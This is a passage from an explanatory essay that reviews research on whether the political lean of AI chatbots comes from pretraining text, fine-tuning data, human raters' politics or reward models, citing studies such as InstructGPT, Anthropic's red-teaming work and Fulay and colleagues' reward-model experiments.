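Fine-tuning made every group's speeches harder to predict but barely changed how the groups ranked. The correlation between the base and chat versions was at least 0.97 for every model. The base models' perplexity also predicted how well the chat versions translated each group's speeches, so the pattern from pretraining affected a task that people use chatbots for. Lerner and Yvon conclude that these differences come from pretraining and that fine-tuning hardly affects them.

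However, the two big mainstream groups, one center-left and one center-right, were the easiest to predict, and the Greens were harder to predict than most groups to their right, so the pattern isn't a left lean. The result was similar for party manifestos in ten languages. All five base models predicted the manifestos of social democratic parties best and those of nationalist parties worst, but they also predicted those of conservative parties better than those of parties further left.

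A model can also predict a party's words well without favoring its views. Large parties may be easier to predict because they produce more text or use more conventional language. A chat model could learn during fine-tuning to favor one side in its answers and still keep all its knowledge of how each party talks.

In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) tested base models another way, by putting real people's survey answers in the prompt as examples. This made the models' own answers more stable. With this method, they found that fine-tuning can change the direction of a model's political bias, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning always preserves what a model learned in pretraining.

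### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues swapped fine-tuning data between OLMo and T5 in an experiment on cognitive bias, then measured how well the finished models formed groups, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means tight, well-separated groups. Grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining therefore mattered more than fine-tuning data, though even the groups based on pretraining were loose.

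The researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral, two models of about the same size that other developers had fine-tuned on the same two datasets. The differences between OLMo and T5 therefore probably don't fully explain the pattern. No one seems to have published the same analysis for political answers.

The closest evidence on whether models inherit the lean of their data comes from an experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 on the same datasets. On immigration, WildChat made both models more neutral, and Alpaca made both more supportive. These shifts roughly match the datasets. Among documents on the test's topics, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. But Bhatia and colleagues studied fine-tuning and left the contribution of pretraining to future work.

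*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* describes a similar experiment with openly partisan data. The researchers took 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, and fine-tuned three base models on rewordings of some of them. The share of Democratic answers in the training data ranged from 0% to 100%. All three models' answers shifted with that share, and when the models answered directly, they exaggerated the data's partisan lean. The amount of exaggeration depended more on the fine-tuning method than on the base model. On questions left out of the training data, the models shifted in the same direction but by less.

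These results suggest that fine-tuning affects political opinions more than cognitive biases. Pretraining could still play a large role, because the base models may have started with similar politics. If Llama's and Qwen's pretraining text is as similar as the corpora that Ceron and colleagues studied, swapping one model for the other would make little political difference.

### Can neutral fine-tuning reveal a hidden lean?

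Rozado suggests that politically neutral fine-tuning might only make a lean from pretraining visible. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and chat versions in three model families, but their results can't rule this out, because a hidden lean that fine-tuning exposed would look the same as one that it created.

If this hypothesis is right, fine-tuning should move models left even when the examples aren't political. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) offers some support. Fine-tuning changed the models' scores, but it made no difference whether the data was political. This result conflicts with the experiments in which partisan data moved models in the intended direction, and the study covered only a few models.

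Fine-tuning on a non-political topic can evidently change a model's political answers as a side effect, so such a shift needn't reveal an underlying political lean. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies moved well away from the original model's political answers, but they usually ended up close to each other, with no clear lean either way.

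It's also hard to be sure that fine-tuning data is neutral. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used models with known political preferences to generate training data for smaller models. The smaller models picked up those preferences even though the data contained no explicit opinion questions. Since chatbots write so much fine-tuning data, apparently harmless examples could carry a lean from the model that wrote them. A model that moved left after such training might have inherited the lean from another chatbot rather than from its own pretraining.

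Fine-tuning also does not always bring out what a model learned earlier. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes a model that had learned compassion for animals from text added between pretraining and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for helpfulness weakened this value considerably, while fine-tuning on code preserved it. The study used only one base model, which had 8 billion parameters. Tam found that a chat model can keep partisan patterns from pretraining in its internal activity while writing balanced text.

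OLMo 3's arbitrary, non-political preferences give some indirect support to the hypothesis that models inherit bias from pretraining. Vo and colleagues found that the more stable an answer was under rewording after supervised fine-tuning, the more often it matched the base model's favorite. Agreement rose from 20.7% for the least stable answers to 62.3% for the most stable. Further training on varied answers reduced even these durable preferences by about two-fifths.

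The ideal two-by-two experiment could test the hypothesis fairly if people wrote one of the fine-tuning sets and kept politics out of it. If fine-tuning on that set shifted only the model pretrained on ordinary web text to the left, that would suggest a hidden lean.

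## Do human raters pass their politics on to the model?

When raters compare answers for preference tuning, their politics could affect what the model learns. Raters could cause a left lean only if they are further left than the public, their politics affect which answers they prefer, the reward model learns those preferences, and the chat model picks them up from the reward model.

The PoliTune experiment showed that models learn partisan preferences when the training data contains them. The evidence that ordinary raters supply such preferences is much weaker.

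### Who the raters are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, 19 of whom answered an anonymous survey. About half of the respondents identified as Southeast Asian and a third as white. Roughly three-quarters were under 35, and 89% had at least an undergraduate degree. Only 17%, or about three people, were American. The survey didn't ask about politics, and the respondents' views are hard to infer from their other answers. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 44% of respondents, and political divisions in their countries don't closely match the American left and right.

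Two Anthropic papers report results from the same survey of American crowdworkers. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 people to provoke a model into harmful answers and to mark which of two replies was worse. Of the 115 who answered the survey, 82% were white and 64% had a college or graduate degree, about twice the national share. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) also surveyed 28 workers from a smaller group that regularly received high-priority tasks, and 71% of those surveyed had degrees. Anthropic didn't ask either group about politics, but American graduates lean Democratic on average, so these raters may have been somewhat left of the public.

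A survey of the whole workforce could also be misleading, because some raters do far more work than others. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't tell which answers came from those 50.

Other projects had unrepresentative raters. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) notes that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among its crowdworkers. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) surveyed 21 raters and found they were more likely to be white and American. The volunteers who answered the survey in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) were mostly men.

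Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions best matched OpenAI's fine-tuned models, such as liberals and well-educated people, resembled the InstructGPT raters. They warned against concluding that the raters were the cause, because OpenAI hadn't published the raters or the data behind its production models. The evidence for the resemblance is also limited, since the survey of InstructGPT raters covered education but not income, religion or politics. None of the surveyed raters was over 65, and people over 65 matched poorly with every model in the study. But that included base models, which no rater had influenced, so a shortage of older raters can't fully explain the mismatch.

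### How far politics affects raters' judgments

Raters' politics can affect what they find offensive. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate the same 15 social media posts. More conservative participants tended to rate anti-Black posts as less racist (correlation −0.44) and less offensive (−0.37). The first correlation means that political leaning accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the racism ratings. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted the ratings better than politics did.

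However, conservatives were more likely to find posts in African American English toxic, and people with conservative and traditionalist attitudes rated vulgar language as more toxic. A model trained on conservative ratings might therefore be stricter about some texts and more permissive about others.

In a second experiment, closer to ordinary rating work, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. For anti-Black posts, Sap and colleagues again found links with raters' beliefs about race and hate speech, but they list no significant link with political leaning. They also tested PerspectiveAPI, a widely used tool that scores text for toxicity. Its scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs, so a system trained on human labels doesn't always reproduce the left's judgments.

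Judging whether a post is racist is different from choosing between two answers about tax policy, and raters may not see many political answers. In the InstructGPT paper, 7.7% of the training prompts for the reward model asked for opinionated content and 1.1% asked for a moral judgment. Politics could have affected other comparisons indirectly, but most probably gave raters little chance to favor one side. OpenAI rarely paid more than one person to rate the same answers, so a political comparison usually reflected a single rater's judgment. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

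Raters don't always agree with themselves, either. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two collections of human ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful different prompts were. The researchers compared the scores each person gave to pairs of items with similar wording or meaning, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. They found such gaps in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because in more than half of those pairs the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. Where the two prompts meant the same thing, 29% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points.

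In 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, the person had rated the same exchange more than once. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases. In other cases, people had reasons to hesitate. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

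Random inconsistency would weaken the effect of raters' politics without removing it. If raters chose at random in half of their comparisons and picked the left-leaning answer in 60% of the rest, they would pick it 55% of the time overall. However, the inconsistency in PluriHarms wasn't purely random. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the others, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

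A developer's choice of which raters to keep can therefore change what a model learns to treat as harmful. That choice may not change the raters' political balance much, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that ideology and demographics explained little or none of the inconsistency.

The most direct test of whether raters pass on their politics would be to have liberals and conservatives compare the same pairs of answers, train one model on each group's choices, and measure the models' political lean. Developers could also vary the mix of raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes jury learning, which models each rater separately and lets the developer decide which groups count and in what proportion. If the finished models' political lean followed the mix, raters' politics would clearly matter. The size of the effect would show whether realistic differences between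 raters are enough to produce the lean seen in commercial chatbots.

### Reward models trained on preferences and on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models directly. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair has a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, as similar as possible in length and style. One pair consists of the claims that clean energy investment will create jobs and that clean energy subsidies distort the market.

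Three publicly available reward models trained on preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was wider in the larger models, but the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason. Using such a reward model in RLHF could move a chat model left. But the test doesn't show that the raters' politics caused the gap. Raters might have rewarded qualities such as politeness or accuracy that the reward models associated with left-leaning text.

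To test whether a lean could arise without preference data, the researchers trained new reward models to score true statements high and false ones low. They started from base versions of Pythia in three sizes and used four datasets. Three datasets already existed: one of science questions, one of facts from Wikipedia, and one of questions that often draw false answers. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, a set of simple facts and falsehoods. The researchers searched all four for political content and removed the little they found. Even so, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset favored the left-leaning statements.

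One possible explanation is writing style. If words such as "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a model could learn to penalize those words and appear to have political views. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler classifier that used only single words and sequences of two or three words. It had no built-in information about politics, so any lean would have to come from wording. Its lean resembled that of the Pythia models with the machine-written facts, so style may explain that result, but there was no clear resemblance with the other three datasets. A classifier this simple could miss subtler features of style, such as tone.

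The lean also varied by topic. The table shows the estimated difference in reward between right-leaning and left-leaning statements on six topics, calculated by adding each topic's effect to the study's baseline. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements received higher rewards.

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on true and false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
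| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both sets of models favored the right on taxation, so neither had simply learned to reward whatever sounds left-wing. The numbers in the two columns can't be compared because reward scores have no fixed unit. Two models could rank every statement in the same order while one model's scores covered a range ten times as wide. The larger numbers in the preference column therefore aren't evidence that training on preferences produced a stronger lean. Comparing the two sets would require dividing each model's gap by the spread of its own scores, as the researchers did when comparing the three preference-trained models.

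The models trained on preferences leaned furthest left on climate change and animal rights, while those trained on facts leaned furthest left on labor unions and leaned right on the death penalty. If ordinary reward models leaned left mainly because they learn to prefer true statements, the two patterns across topics would probably be more alike.

### Accuracy or skewed data?

These results show that a reward model can acquire a left lean without learning anyone's political preferences. Pretraining is a plausible source of the lean. A base model may have learned to associate the style and subjects of factual writing with left-leaning positions. Training it to reward facts would then also raise its scores for those positions. Pythia's pretraining corpus, the Pile, had the strongest left skew of the four corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined. After training on the same facts, larger Pythia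 models usually leaned further left than smaller ones, which fits this explanation because larger models learn more from pretraining. Fulay and colleagues suggest that knowledge from pretraining may explain the differences between topics, but they leave open the cause of the overall lean.

Another explanation is that left-leaning claims are more often accurate, so a model that learns to recognize truth will favor them. This could be true of some of the pairs, but many of the statements are about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, which a science dataset can't settle. If accuracy were the cause, the lean would probably be especially strong on climate change, where one side's claims more often conflict with established science. The models trained on facts leaned only slightly left on that topic, although many of the climate statements may have been about policy rather than science.

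The data may also have been skewed. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more moderate or more factual in tone. The researchers checked random samples and found no statements on the wrong side, but statements from one side could still sound more persuasive or natural. The collections of facts could be skewed too, even without political items, if their authors chose subjects that one side writes about more.

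Several experiments could separate these explanations. If accuracy is the cause, the lean should appear mainly in pairs that make checkable claims, and it should reverse where the right-leaning claim is correct. If GPT-3.5's writing is the cause, the lean should shrink when conservatives and liberals write their own sides' statements. Training models with different pretraining data on the same facts would test whether the associations come from pretraining. If the lean persisted after training on shuffled true and false labels, learning to prefer the truth couldn't be its cause.

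### Instructions, AI feedback and chatbot-written data

Even when raters make the choices, developers tell them what to look for. When choosing raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI favored people who agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, including political ones, and how to rank answers. The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that the model learned the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'. For example, OpenAI told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions.

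An instruction like that might make answers to political questions more neutral, but other instructions could favor one side without mentioning politics. In its guidelines for judging the finished model, OpenAI told raters to mark down answers that denigrate members of certain groups, and people on the left and right disagree about what counts as denigrating. Defining such terms more precisely makes the ratings depend more on the developer's judgment and less on the raters' politics. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues mostly let raters use common sense to decide what was helpful or harmless, which left more room for the raters' own values.

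Developers can also replace human raters with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, a model compares answers using principles the developer wrote. Coyne points out that the principles express the developer's preferences, while the model's understanding of them comes from its pretraining data. If that model associates fairness or harm with one side's positions, it could pass on a political lean from pretraining, even without human raters and even if the principles never mention politics.

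Raters could also influence later models indirectly. If their preferences gave an early chatbot a political lean, a later model fine-tuned on that chatbot's writing could pick it up, even without new human ratings.

It's unclear how much developers still rely on human raters in 2026. Coyne describes RLHF as the dominant method for learning from preferences, and AI feedback as a major new trend that is cheaper and easier to scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say preference judgments are still central to safety training, personalization and evaluation, but accept that these judgments may matter less as developers turn to machine-written data and to rewards that a computer can check. Neither paper estimates how much of any company's preference data comes from people.
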